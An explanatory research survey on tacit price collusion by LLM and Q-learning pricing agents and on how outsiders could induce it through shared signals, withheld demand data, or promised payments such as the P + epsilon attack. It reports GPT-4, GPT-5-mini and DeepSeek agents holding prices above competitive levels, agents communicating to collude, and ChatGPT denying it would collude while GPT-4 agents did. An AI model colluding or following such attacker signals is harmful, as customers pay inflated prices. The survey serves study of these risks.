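To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. Across 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small, and the intervention also erased the agent's other notes, but the fact that prices moved in opposite directions suggests that the agents acted on what the sentences said.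 Concern about price wars seems to be part of the explanation, but it can't be shown to be the main part, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

The agents also lowered their own prices slightly after a rival cut its price. Fish and colleagues' estimates imply that agents with the more collusive prompt would eventually match about 20% of a lasting price cut, and agents with the other prompt about 3%. The agents' expectation of a price war may have done more to keep prices high than actual retaliation did.

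In another 21 runs, one seller used one of the two prompts and its rival used the other. Both agents charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. So a seller that expects its rival's agent to be cooperative has a reason to give its own agent more aggressive instructions. If both sellers do this, they lose some of the collusive profit.

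Keppo and colleagues varied the agents more widely. Most of them ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for myopic ones. A run ended after 1,000 rounds, or once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. The table compares two-seller experiments from both papers, all using the market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

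| Study | Agents | Runs | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-4, prompt mentions undercutting | 21 | 1.69 | +15% |
| Fish and colleagues | Two GPT-5.2, prompt stresses profitability | 21 | 1.79 | +22% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two patient DeepSeek | 10 | 1.80 | +22% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Patient and myopic DeepSeek | 10 | 1.62 | +10% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two myopic DeepSeek | 10 | 1.47 | about 0% |
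| Keppo and colleagues | Patient DeepSeek and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 10 | 1.58 (lower of the two final prices) | +8% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two patient GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.31 | +57% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Patient and myopic GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.00 | +36% |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two patient GPT-5-mini, told not to collude | 5 | 1.04 | −29% |

Patience makes a large difference in these results, but Fish and colleagues found almost no effect from telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. Prices averaged 1.69 over 12 runs, the same as without the instruction. The agents even wrote about price wars more often, and Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the agents consider it more. The two findings are compatible because a vague preference for early profits is much weaker than an instruction to ignore the future.

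Keppo and colleagues argue that pairing different kinds of algorithm breaks up collusion. They trained two Q-learning agents on each other, then replaced one with an LLM agent. The LLM agent tried to hold a stable price, while the Q-learning agent kept changing its own. No run met the 5% rule, but that rule measures whether sellers charge similar prices, not whether customers pay too much, and two myopic agents that competed fully also met it. When the Q-learning agent stopped learning before the pairing, the lower of the two final prices was 1.51, close to the competitive level. When it kept learning, that price was 1.58, about the same as in the experiment where one LLM agent couldn't see its competitor's prices, a result they classify as moderate collusion.

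Keppo and colleagues' increases of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers are too low, because all three are measured against the competitive price for two sellers. In their market, the competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three agents settled on 2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers in this market. Collusion still weakens after the third seller, but even five agents charged more than the competitive price, although they never converged. The 15% is based on the lowest of the five final prices, so the other agents charged at least that much.

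GPT-5-mini's prices were more extreme. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, which left customers worse off than under a monopoly. At that price, each agent would lose so many customers that it would earn about 23.9 per round, only 7% more than under competition. A large price increase therefore doesn't always raise profits much.

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, the agents stopped colluding but priced well below the competitive level. Prices fell to about 1.04, just above cost, where a seller makes only about a tenth of the competitive profit. The one exception was the pair in which one agent couldn't see the other's prices. That pair's average price was 1.44 with the instruction, close to the competitive level. Two myopic agents set prices near cost even without the instruction, so part of the effect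 may come from how this model handles the pricing task. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that owners would want to add such an instruction, or that a regulator could check that they had.

LLM agents can collude as buyers too. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. Competition should drive bids up to the item's full value and leave the bidders with no profit. Each bidder kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often. The researchers ran each version 12 times. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, small groups of LLM bidders colluded in repeated Dutch auctions, where the offer changes step by step until a bidder accepts it, so bidders can collude by waiting.

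Agents can also divide up a market instead of raising a price together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LLM agents chose how much of several goods to produce. Without exchanging messages, they came to specialise in different goods, which left each with less competition.

### From simulated markets to real ones

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined how margins changed as stations adopted pricing algorithms. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted one. This fits collusion better than it fits skill at judging demand, since a lone adopter should benefit from that skill too. But the study covers pricing software in general, so it doesn't show whether Q-learning or LLM agents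 were colluding, or whether punishment was involved.

In laboratory experiments too, similar competitors collude more readily. Identical deterministic algorithms collude most reliably, and most of the differences that Keppo and colleagues tested weakened collusion. A difference in model size hardly lowered prices, but it more than doubled the time the agents took to settle. In several experiments, having few sellers and a long time horizon also favoured collusion. Seeing rivals' prices helps LLM agents collude, although the simplest learning algorithms can collude without seeing them.

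These findings are less independent than they appear, because Calvano, Fish, Keppo and their colleagues all used the same simulated market, with the same demand function and costs. In the main experiments, two sellers offer equally good products, no sellers enter or leave, and customers respond to prices in a fixed way. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added small random changes in demand or made one product better than the other, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities.

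The pace is more realistic for LLM agents than for Q-learning. Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs met the 5% rule after 195 rounds on average, which is more than six months for a shop that reprices daily but about eight days for one that reprices hourly. Over six months, costs change, new products arrive and owners rewrite their prompts. None of the experiments tested whether collusion would survive all of these changes.

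Collusion could be easier in real deployments, because agents with internet access may have ways to reach each other besides prices, which were the only channel in these experiments. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which LLM agents that could communicate did so to collude. Companies are also beginning to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba, though this doesn't mean that these companies' systems collude or even set prices without human approval.

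An owner who wants to avoid collusion can't rely on asking the agent whether it will collude. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller to collude with others. It answered no, and called such coordination illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions. But in their experiments, GPT-4 agents had already priced well above the competitive level under instructions a seller could have written in good faith.

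## What can an attacker achieve with a shared signal?

Suppose two AI agents bid every day for advertising space on the same website. If both bid aggressively, they drive up the price and earn 1 each. If only one does, it wins the best space and earns 8, while the other takes what is left and earns 2. If both bid passively, they earn 5 each.

| | B is aggressive | B is passive |
|---|---|---|
| A is aggressive | A earns 1, B earns 1 | A earns 8, B earns 2 |
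| A is passive | A earns 2, B earns 8 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Unlike the pricing game, this game has no dominant action, because each agent does best by doing the opposite of its rival. There are two Nash equilibria in which one agent is aggressive and the other passive, but both agents want the aggressive role, and nothing in the game determines which of them should have it.

Identical agents in this position may end up choosing at random. If B is aggressive with probability *p*, A earns *p* + 8(1 − *p*) on average by being aggressive and 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) by being passive. These are equal when *p* is 0.75, so if both agents are aggressive with that probability, neither gains by changing. Each then earns 2.75 on average, because both bid aggressively in 56% of the auctions.

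Now an outsider tosses a coin in public before each auction. On heads, A is aggressive and B is passive, and on tails they swap. Each agent earns 8 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 5. An agent that disobeys gets 5 instead of 8 when its role is aggressive, and 1 instead of 2 when its role is passive. The outsider has nearly doubled the bidders' earnings without paying them anything, presumably at the website's expense.

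### Correlated equilibrium

The coin is a correlation device, and following it is a correlated equilibrium. Franklin and colleagues credit the idea to two papers by Robert Aumann, from 1974 and 1987. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) calls the traffic light the most prominent example. A driver who sees green expects the crossing traffic to have a red light and stop, so the driver's best choice is to drive on, while the best choice for the crossing traffic is to stop.

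In general, a device picks a combination of actions *a* with probability *π*(*a*) and tells each agent only its own part, *aᵢ*. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by replacing the action it was told to take with another one, *aᵢ*′:

Σ *π*(*aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) × [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*′, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

Here *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and the sum runs over all of them. This obedience condition has to hold for every agent, every action the device might recommend and every alternative. Each agent only has to expect the others to follow the device, and doesn't have to trust it or know who runs it.

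After a public coin toss, everyone knows what everyone else is supposed to do, so a public signal can only switch the agents between Nash equilibria. Private messages can do more. Suppose the outsider draws one of seven cards. Three make A aggressive and B passive, three do the reverse, and one makes both passive. The outsider tells each agent only its own role. An agent told to be passive then faces a 3 in 4 chance that its rival is aggressive. It earns 2.75 on average whether or not it obeys, so it has no reason to disobey. Both agents bid passively in one auction out of seven, whereas a public signal could achieve this in at most one out of 16. The bidders earn no more than with the coin, but an attacker who profits when both bid passively might prefer the cards. The attacker would need a separate channel to each agent, though, which is harder to get than control of a public index.

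### Why a signal can't raise prices in a single round

The pricing game has only one equilibrium, so a shared signal can't move the agents to another. Suppose a device tells A to set High, and A believes that B will set High with probability *q*. A earns 2 + 8*q* if it obeys and 5 + 10*q* if it sets Low instead, so disobeying earns it 3 + 2*q* more, which is positive for every *q*. No correlated equilibrium can therefore recommend High. The same argument rules out any strictly dominated action, meaning one that earns less than some other action whatever the rivals do. Using private messages or a more elaborate signal doesn't change this result.

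This conclusion also covers no-regret learners, which are agents that learn by trial and error and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. If such an agent set High in a tenth of all rounds, it would have earned at least 0.3 more per round by always setting Low against the same rival prices. A no-regret learner must therefore stop setting High almost entirely.

A meaningless signal could, however, make a dominated action look profitable to learners that misjudge their options. In the model of Douglas and colleagues, High is the dominated action, but it looks better than Low once the rival matches an agent's price in more than 13 out of 18 rounds. Suppose a signal points to each price equally often, and both agents follow it in some rounds and choose at random in the rest. They pass that threshold if they follow the signal in more than four out of nine rounds.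 This is only arithmetic on their model, and it doesn't explain why the agents would start following the signal.

### Starting a price rise in repeated play

By the folk theorem, patient agents that meet repeatedly have many equilibria, and a signal can select one. Suppose two agents with a discount factor of 0.9 are both setting Low. An index jumps, and A considers moving to High. It would stay there if B also moved, and otherwise return to Low permanently.

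If B moves too, A's profits are worth 100 in today's terms, compared with 60 if A had stayed at Low that day and triggered a price war. If B doesn't move, A makes 47 instead of the 50 it would have made by staying at Low. Moving therefore gains A 40 or loses it 3, so A should move if it thinks there is more than a 7% chance that B will.

The required chance rises quickly as the agents become less patient. At a discount factor of 0.6 it is 55%, and at 0.5 A would have to be certain. The signal helps by getting the agents to try on the same day. For patient agents, even a weak suspicion that rivals will react to the index may be enough, and if the first attempt fails, they can try again at the next jump.

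Agents can also use a signal to decide whose turn it is to undercut. Sellers in the pricing game that alternate every day need a discount factor of only 0.3, because the seller that gives way today is sure to profit tomorrow. If a public coin assigns the roles each day, a seller might have to give way several days in a row, so the threshold rises to about 0.46. Both thresholds are below the 0.5 that sellers need to keep both prices High. The date is therefore better than a coin for coordinating turns. Agents that can count days can alternate without an outsider, but they need some way to settle who goes first.

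In all these cases the signal could be a sunspot in Cass and Shell's sense, which matters only because the agents expect each other to react to it. A demand index is different because the agents may believe it measures actual demand.

### When the agents take the signal for news

Undercutting is most tempting when demand is strong. If profits in the pricing game are randomly 50% above or below average and the agents know which, they need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep both prices High every day, compared with 0.5 if they don't know.

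In Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 model, as summarised in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), a cartel lowers its prices when demand is high so that its members have less to gain from undercutting. An attacker who plants false news of strong demand could therefore break up the collusion they want. With a discount factor of 0.55, an agent that believed the news would expect to gain 7.5 instead of 5 by undercutting, and to lose only about 6.1 afterwards.

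By the same logic, false news of weak demand should make collusion more stable, because undercutting earns little when few customers are buying. Language models may not behave this way. In Lee and Park's simulated market, a remark about stagnating demand set off a price war between two GPT-4o agents, even though only one of them had received it.

In information design, the designer knows something that the players don't, such as today's demand, and commits to a rule for turning that information into messages. If every player then does best by following its message, the outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The obedience condition is the same as before, except that each player also averages over the market states that are still possible given its message.

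Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* that such an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which players also observe the advice. They also prove that a designer who can pay the players but not advise them sometimes can't steer them to the best equilibrium, if it requires them to randomise. Signals can therefore be useful even to an attacker who can pay the agents.

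### Hiding demand from a cartel

Sugaya and Wolitzky work out what a designer should reveal to maximize the sellers' profit. Their motivation is third-party pricing software such as RealPage's, which recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024. In their model, an intermediary sees each round's demand and tells all sellers something about it, under a rule they know. The products are identical, so the cheapest seller takes the whole market, and everyone can see past prices.

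The best rule has a cutoff. When demand is below it, the intermediary discloses demand exactly, and the sellers charge the monopoly price for that level. When demand is above it, the intermediary reveals only that demand is high, so the sellers charge the monopoly price for average demand on such days and never learn which days are exceptionally good for undercutting.

For a numerical example, suppose there are two sellers without costs. If the price is *p*, they sell *s* − *p* items between them, where *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Applying Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulas gives these average joint profits:

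| Discount factor | Profit if sellers know demand | Profit under the best rule | Range of *s* that the rule hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,500 | 5,625 | 100 to 200 (all days) |
| 0.52 | about 4,110 | about 5,700 | 114 to 200 |
| 0.60 | about 5,730 | about 5,830 | 174 to 200 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, one of the sellers will undercut on any day when colluding would earn them more than they expect to make on an average day. If they know each day's demand, their profit therefore has to be the same every day, and it can't exceed 2,500, the most they can make on the weakest day. To stay at that profit on the strongest day, they have to cut the price to about 13. If they know nothing about demand, they can charge 75 every day.

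Concealment more than doubles the profit when the sellers are barely patient enough to collude, but it adds less than 2% by the time their discount factor reaches 0.6. At an intermediate discount factor of 0.52, the intermediary hides demand above 114, and the sellers charge about 79 on those days. A monopolist would charge less on many of them, but charging more then allows the sellers to charge the same price on the busiest days.

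Concealing demand never lowers the price on any day compared with full disclosure, and it leaves customers worse off overall. The best disclosure rule depends on the market. In a simple model of differentiated products, it generally hides a middle range of demand and reveals the highest and lowest levels. When high-demand days tend to follow one another, the intermediary reveals more after a low-demand day, because sellers are then less tempted to undercut each other.

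An attacker would find this harder than planting a sunspot. It would have to know demand better than the sellers' agents do, and the agents would have to lack another source for the same information. The intermediary in the model is also on the sellers' side and follows a rule that they understand. A regulator could use the same tool to help customers. For one simple demand curve, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that customers do best if sellers learn only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. News of high demand then sets off a price war.

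### Does a more precise signal work better?

Franklin and colleagues claim that the trap's efficacy is "proportional to the precision and frequency of the shared signal". They cite two papers, but neither is about a signal an outsider has planted, and neither uses "precision" to mean how clearly agents can recognise one.

The older paper, *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 1999; published 2002), is about signals of past behaviour. If all players see the same imperfect record, they can use it to start and stop punishments together. The paper shows that this coordination can break down if their readings differ even slightly. An agent that has seen evidence of a price cut may believe that its rival hasn't, and would then rather not start a price war alone.

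Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show which strategies remain equilibria when readings are almost public, meaning that whatever an agent reads, it can be nearly certain that the others read the same. Strategies that depend only on the last few readings remain equilibria if the readings are close enough to public. Strategies in which an early reading can affect behaviour forever, such as grim trigger, generally do not, provided that the private readings are varied enough.

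Suppose two agents follow grim trigger and watch a feed that shows whether anyone undercut yesterday. If, on 1% of days, each independently gets a false report of a price cut, the first false alarm comes after about 50 days on average and ends the collusion for good. If the agents instead act only on recent readings, an old disagreement between their readings eventually drops out of both their records.

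The agents need to agree about what they saw, but the signal doesn't have to be accurate. An index full of errors can coordinate them well if they all read the same errors. Even an accurate index may fail if each agent receives a slightly different version. Franklin and colleagues argue elsewhere in their paper that agents with similar training data, rewards or underlying models are likely to respond alike, and this similarity could matter as much as the quality of the signal.

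Mailath and Morris test only whether particular strategies survive, so their result does not show that collusion is impossible. They note that other researchers have proved folk theorems for private monitoring using strategies that randomise. They also think their findings underline the importance of public communication. A planted signal might substitute for that communication, for instance by marking a day on which all agents ignore past price cuts and return to High.

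The other cited paper is *Demand forecasting, signal precision, and collusion with hidden actions* (Martin and Rasch, 2024), which grew out of the working paper *Collusion by Algorithm* (2022). The working paper contradicts a simple reading of the claim. In its model, two sellers share a forecast of whether there will be any customers in the next round. The forecast is correct with probability *ρ*. Some customers are loyal to one seller, and the rest buy from the cheapest seller they know about. To win them, a seller has to pay to promote a lower price.

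If sellers can see each other's prices, the forecast's precision has no effect on their collusive profit. If they can't, a price war follows whenever a seller makes no sales after a good forecast, whether or not its rival cheated, as in Tirole's model. A more precise forecast then makes cheating more tempting, because the seller is less likely to waste money on promotion when there are no customers. But it also makes false alarms rarer, and the price wars can be shorter.

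As the forecast becomes more precise, the profit from collusion first falls and then recovers. In Martin and Rasch's example with a discount factor of 0.9, profit is lowest at a precision of about 0.89. By their formula, profit at that point is only 0.6% below what sellers with visible prices would earn, and the gap never exceeds about 9% for any choice of the model's parameters. In the same example, price wars shorten from 4.4 rounds at a precision of 0.8 to 2.4 as the forecast becomes perfect.

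The working paper gives Franklin and colleagues more support when sellers are less patient. When prices are hidden and the discount factor is 0.7, the sellers in the example can't collude unless the forecast is at least 93% accurate. A more precise signal can therefore make collusion possible in such a market, but the effect depends on reaching that threshold and isn't proportional to the gain in precision.

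Other research on forecasts is similarly divided. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019), also titled *Collusion by Algorithm*, find that better demand forecasts can lead to lower prices, because sellers can see when undercutting would be most profitable. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (2025) proposes that regulators limit the precision of the data that pricing algorithms receive. In its model, a seller asks an algorithm to estimate its rival's demand and bases its price on the answer. Making that estimate less precise weakens collusion.

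Sugaya and Wolitzky help to explain the disagreement. In their model, a more accurate intermediary always increases the cartel's profit, because it can withhold information that would tempt the sellers to undercut each other. Earlier models that found mixed effects assumed that the sellers see all of the algorithm's information. An attacker who wants to exploit real information about demand therefore benefits from precise data but should often give the agents a coarser signal. If the attacker only wants to plant a sunspot, the signal doesn't have to be accurate about demand, only easy for every agent to recognise.

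### How often does the signal have to appear?

Neither Martin and Rasch's working paper nor Mailath and Morris's later article tests the claim about frequency, since the players in both models receive exactly one signal per round. The pricing game suggests when it would be true. Suppose two agents set High only on days when an index jumps, which it does at random on a share *f* of days. An agent that undercuts on such a day gains 5, and as punishment both set Low on all later jump days, which costs it 5 each time. Undercutting is unprofitable if

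*δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *f*).

The threshold discount factor is the usual 0.5 if the index jumps every day, 0.67 if it jumps on half the days, and 0.91 if it jumps on one day in ten. It rises because rarer signals give the agents less future profit to protect. At a discount factor of 0.9, the index has to jump at least once every nine days on average to sustain collusion.

This is unlikely to constrain agents that reprice often and discount the future only at ordinary interest rates. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller that reprices daily could sustain collusion even if the index jumped only once every ten years. If a jump starts a lasting price rise instead of a single day of high prices, one successful jump is enough.

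Learning is a more likely obstacle. A Q-learning agent that treats the signal as part of the state keeps separate estimates for days with a jump and can update them only on those days. If the index jumps one day in 20, an agent that reprices daily needs about 55 years to see 1,000 jumps. An agent that reprices every minute needs about two weeks if the index jumps in one round out of 20. An LLM agent that sees the last 100 rounds, like those in Fish and colleagues' experiments, would have about five examples to learn from. It might need fewer examples if it can recognise the pattern from its model's training.

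A signal can also be too frequent. If the index jumps every day, the agents can't use a jump to know when to start, and they can't compare days with a jump to days without one.

### Can agents learn to use an arbitrary signal?

So far, the agents have been either told to follow the signal or assumed to understand it. In 2021, Danassis and colleagues tested whether learning agents would find a use for an unexplained signal. In their simulation, up to 64 agents fished from a common stock. Each round, every agent chose how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch depended on that effort and on how many fish were left. The stock then regrew at a rate that depended on its size. Each agent kept the proceeds of its own catch, but all of them suffered if the stock shrank.

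The agents used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards which action to take. Each agent learned independently and could observe only its own past actions and rewards, not the fish stock, the number of other agents or what they did. Danassis and colleagues then gave all the agents one more input, a repeating sequence of arbitrary integers unrelated to the fish. They didn't change the rewards or the learning algorithm, and the agents still couldn't communicate.

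With the signal, the agents' total earnings rose by 258% on average across the settings tested, and by up to 3,306%. The range of conditions in which they could fish without exhausting the stock grew by 46% on average. Where fish were scarce, the agents settled on a strategy 13% faster on average. The signal let them develop conventions, such as taking turns or leaving the stock to recover at certain points in the cycle. Without it, they often didn't learn to fish sustainably, although in principle they could have.

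The signal worked although it had no meaning and nobody told the agents how to respond to it, which is encouraging for an attacker. Agents that take turns fishing also resemble sellers that take turns undercutting. But the attacker's task is harder in a pricing market than in the fishery. Overfishing depletes the stock, so the agents suffer even if nobody retaliates. In the pricing game, a seller that undercuts loses future profit only if its rivals respond, and the agents would have to learn that response as well as the meaning of the signal.

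Danassis and colleagues also fed the sequence directly into every agent's network as one of a few inputs. An agent that reads a public demand index among hundreds of other figures would first have to discover that the index matters, and its rivals would have to settle on the same index.

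## What can an attacker achieve with payments and promises?

In a single round of the pricing game, a signal can't make a seller charge High, but a large enough bonus can. The cost depends on how large the bonus must be and how often the outsider has to pay it.

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies an outsider who can influence agents only by promising non-negative payments that depend on what they do. The agents believe these promises, but the outsider can't change the rules of the game, forbid an action or fine anyone. The paper assumes only that agents avoid dominated actions, meaning those for which some other action is never worse and sometimes better. If the outsider makes each agent's part of the target outcome dominant, it can predict what the agents will do without knowing what they expect of each other.

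### The price of an outcome

Let *k* be the total that the outsider has to pay once the agents play the target outcome *z*. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible *k* is

*k*(*z*) = Σ max [*uᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *uᵢ*(*zᵢ*, *z*₋ᵢ)]

The sum runs over the agents, and the maximum over all the actions *xᵢ* open to agent *i*. The formula adds up the most each agent could gain by deviating while the others stick to the target. The outsider has to cover each agent's gain, or that agent would deviate. The outsider can promise any amount for other combinations of actions, because it won't have to pay those amounts if the agents play the target.

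In the pricing game, a seller gains 5 by undercutting a rival that sets High. To offset this, the outsider could promise each seller 5 if both set High, and 4 to a seller that sets High alone. Against a rival that sets High, a seller then earns 15 from either price. Against a rival that sets Low, it earns 6 from High and 5 from Low. High is therefore weakly dominant, and a slightly larger bonus when both set High would make it strictly dominant. With the original bonuses, the outsider pays 10 per round if both sellers set High.

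That is expensive, because collusion raises the sellers' joint profit only from 10 to 20. An investor who owned the same share of each seller would get back that share of the extra profit and of the bonuses, so they would have to own half of each seller to break even.

A seller couldn't profit from paying its rival either. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) finds that a player who wants to bring about an outcome doesn't have to pay the part of *k* that its own agent would have needed. Seller A would therefore pay 5 per round instead of 10, leaving it with 10 − 5 = 5, the same as it earns under competition. Payments of this size make sense only for an outsider with more at stake, such as a large firm that sells a substitute.

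The outsider also has to observe what the agents do. Shops post their prices, but a seller could post High, collect the bonus and give its customers secret discounts.

Private information can make an outcome impossible to buy at any price. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, the outsider wants a player to choose one action in one situation and a different action in another, but it can't see which situation the player is in, so it has to make the same promises in both. The payment for the first action has to be at least 7 higher than the payment for the second to work in the first situation, and at least 1 lower to work in the other. An attacker who wants a seller to choose High regardless of its costs avoids this contradiction, but has to offer enough to persuade the seller with the most to gain from undercutting.

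Finding the cheapest promises is much harder when the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, such as any price above a certain level. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two players, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for games with few players and few strategies.

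### Promises that cost nothing

If the target is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating, so *k* is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that Nash equilibria are the only single outcomes an outsider can get for free.

Each of the two agents that bid for advertising space wants to be aggressive while the other is passive. Suppose the outsider wants A to be aggressive and B to be passive. It promises to pay A 2 if both are aggressive, and B 4 if both are passive. A now earns more by being aggressive than by being passive, whether B is aggressive (3 instead of 2) or passive (8 instead of 5). B earns more by being passive than by being aggressive, whether A is aggressive (2 instead of 1) or passive (9 instead of 8). Each agent therefore has a dominant action, and they play the outsider's target. The outsider owes nothing because neither condition for payment is met.

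The same method works for correlated equilibria. The outsider sends each agent a private recommendation and promises a large payment to any agent that obeys while another disobeys. Obeying becomes a dominant strategy, so every agent obeys and the outsider never has to pay. The agents must believe the outsider's promise, but they no longer need to expect each other to obey.

Promises that the attacker never has to pay out can also do harm. *Manipulation in Games* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues) finds that a malicious designer can often make the players worse off by more than it spends, sometimes without spending anything. An attacker can even make money by threatening to make promises. In the model of *Game Manipulators* (2023), an outsider asks a player for a fee to leave the game alone. If the player refuses, the outsider makes a binding offer that distorts the payoffs. The player's best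 choice is to pay the fee.

### The P + epsilon attack

A well-known example of a free promise comes from blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. Programs on a blockchain sometimes need facts about the outside world, and a scheme called SchellingCoin obtains them by a vote. Every voter who agrees with the majority earns a reward *P*, and the others get nothing. A voter who expects everyone else to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too. But everyone voting for the same wrong answer is also a Nash equilibrium.

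Andrew Miller found a way to exploit this, which Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described on the blog of the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker promises slightly more than *P* to everyone who votes wrongly, but only if the majority votes rightly. If *P* is 10 and the attacker promises 11, a voter's payoffs are:

| | You vote rightly | You vote wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes rightly | 10 | 11 |
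| Majority votes wrongly | 0 | 10 |

Voting wrongly earns more in both rows. If all voters care only about money, they all vote wrongly, and the attacker gets the result it wanted without paying anything. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail has a reason to support it, because the attacker covers the voter's loss if it does fail.

Buterin applies the same argument to Bitcoin, where computers called miners extend the ledger. If the ledger splits into two versions, miners receive the reward, 25 bitcoins at the time, only for work on the version that wins. An attacker who wants its own version to win could promise 25.01 bitcoins to everyone who works on that version, payable only if that version loses. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has survived despite this weakness, perhaps because attackers can't be sure that enough miners care only about money.

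The attack depends on the conditions under which the attacker pays. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares bribes paid for a participant's behaviour, whether or not the attack works, with bribes paid only if it succeeds. When bribes reward behaviour, everyone taking the bribe is an equilibrium, but everyone following the rules is not. When bribes depend on success, both are equilibria. In Miller's attack, the attacker pays only if the attack fails.

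The pricing game shows what each condition would do to collusion. Suppose that the outsider offers a bonus of 6 for setting High:

| When a seller gets the bonus for High | Equilibria in a single round, if the sellers don't randomise | What the outsider pays |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Both set High | 12 |
| Only if the other seller also sets High | Both set High, or both set Low | 12 or nothing |
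| Only if the other seller sets Low | One sets High and the other sets Low | 6 |

Paying only on failure doesn't work here, because High/High isn't an equilibrium of a single round. If both sellers set High, neither gets the bonus, and each wants to undercut the other. Miller's trick can produce collusion only if something else already makes High/High stable.

### Deposits, counter-bribes and joint reasoning

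The promise has to be credible. Buterin suggests that an attacker could stake its reputation, use a trusted escrow service or lock the money into a contract that pays automatically. In a vote with 99 participants, at most 49 can vote wrongly and still lose, so the attacker must show that it could pay 11 to each of them, or 539 in total.

Defenders can raise that amount. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a scheme in which voters put down deposits, and those in the minority lose more the closer the vote is. If the deposit is 200 and a voter can lose all of it, the attacker has to promise more than 210 to each person who votes wrongly and show that it has over 10,000. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but fewer people have enough money to try it.

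Someone the attack would harm can also make a counter-offer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers what happens when each side promises to pay its supporters if it loses the vote. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the loser pays, and it may owe bribes to almost half the voters. The higher bidder isn't certain to win, because some voters are honest and others never hear about the offers.

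The post suggests that voters will choose at random, backing the higher bribe *H* over the lower bribe *L* with probability *H*/(*H* + *L*). That can't be an equilibrium in a large vote. With bribes of 30 and 20, each voter would back the higher bidder with 60% probability. Among 99 voters, the higher bidder would win about 98% of the time, so a voter would earn more by backing the lower bidder and collecting 20. With a reward of 10, voters are indifferent only if the higher bidder wins about two-thirds of the time, which requires an almost even split. The near-even split strengthens the post's conclusion, because the losing bidder has to pay nearly half the voters.

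A reply to the post, citing Abramowicz (2019), describes a real case from outside cryptocurrency. In the takeover fight in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, one side made shareholders an offer of this kind and the other side responded with its own. Customers of colluding sellers are less likely to make a counteroffer, because there are many of them and each loses only a little, though a large buyer might.

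Voters may also consider what everyone in their position would do. *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (DanielVarga, 2015) turns the attack into a game with 99 players in which everyone also loses 1 if the attack succeeds. A commenter, Woett, noticed that the game has an equilibrium in which 50 players vote correctly and 49 vote wrongly. The 49 collect 11 each from the attacker. If one of the 50 switched, the attack would succeed and that player would get 9 instead of 10. Voting wrongly is therefore not dominant in this game, because a deciding voter does worse by it. In Buterin's original version, a deciding voter gets *P* either way, so voting wrongly remains dominant in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense, which allows ties.

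Buterin replied that such a finely balanced split is unrealistic in a large group, where a voter's chance of deciding the outcome is close to zero. He agreed that voters who reason jointly should each vote wrongly with a probability just under one half. The correct answer would usually win, and the attacker would have to pay almost half of the voters. But each voter could earn more by always voting wrongly, so the plan fails unless voters are confident that the others reason as they do. DanielVarga argued that this confidence is most justified among copies of the same software.

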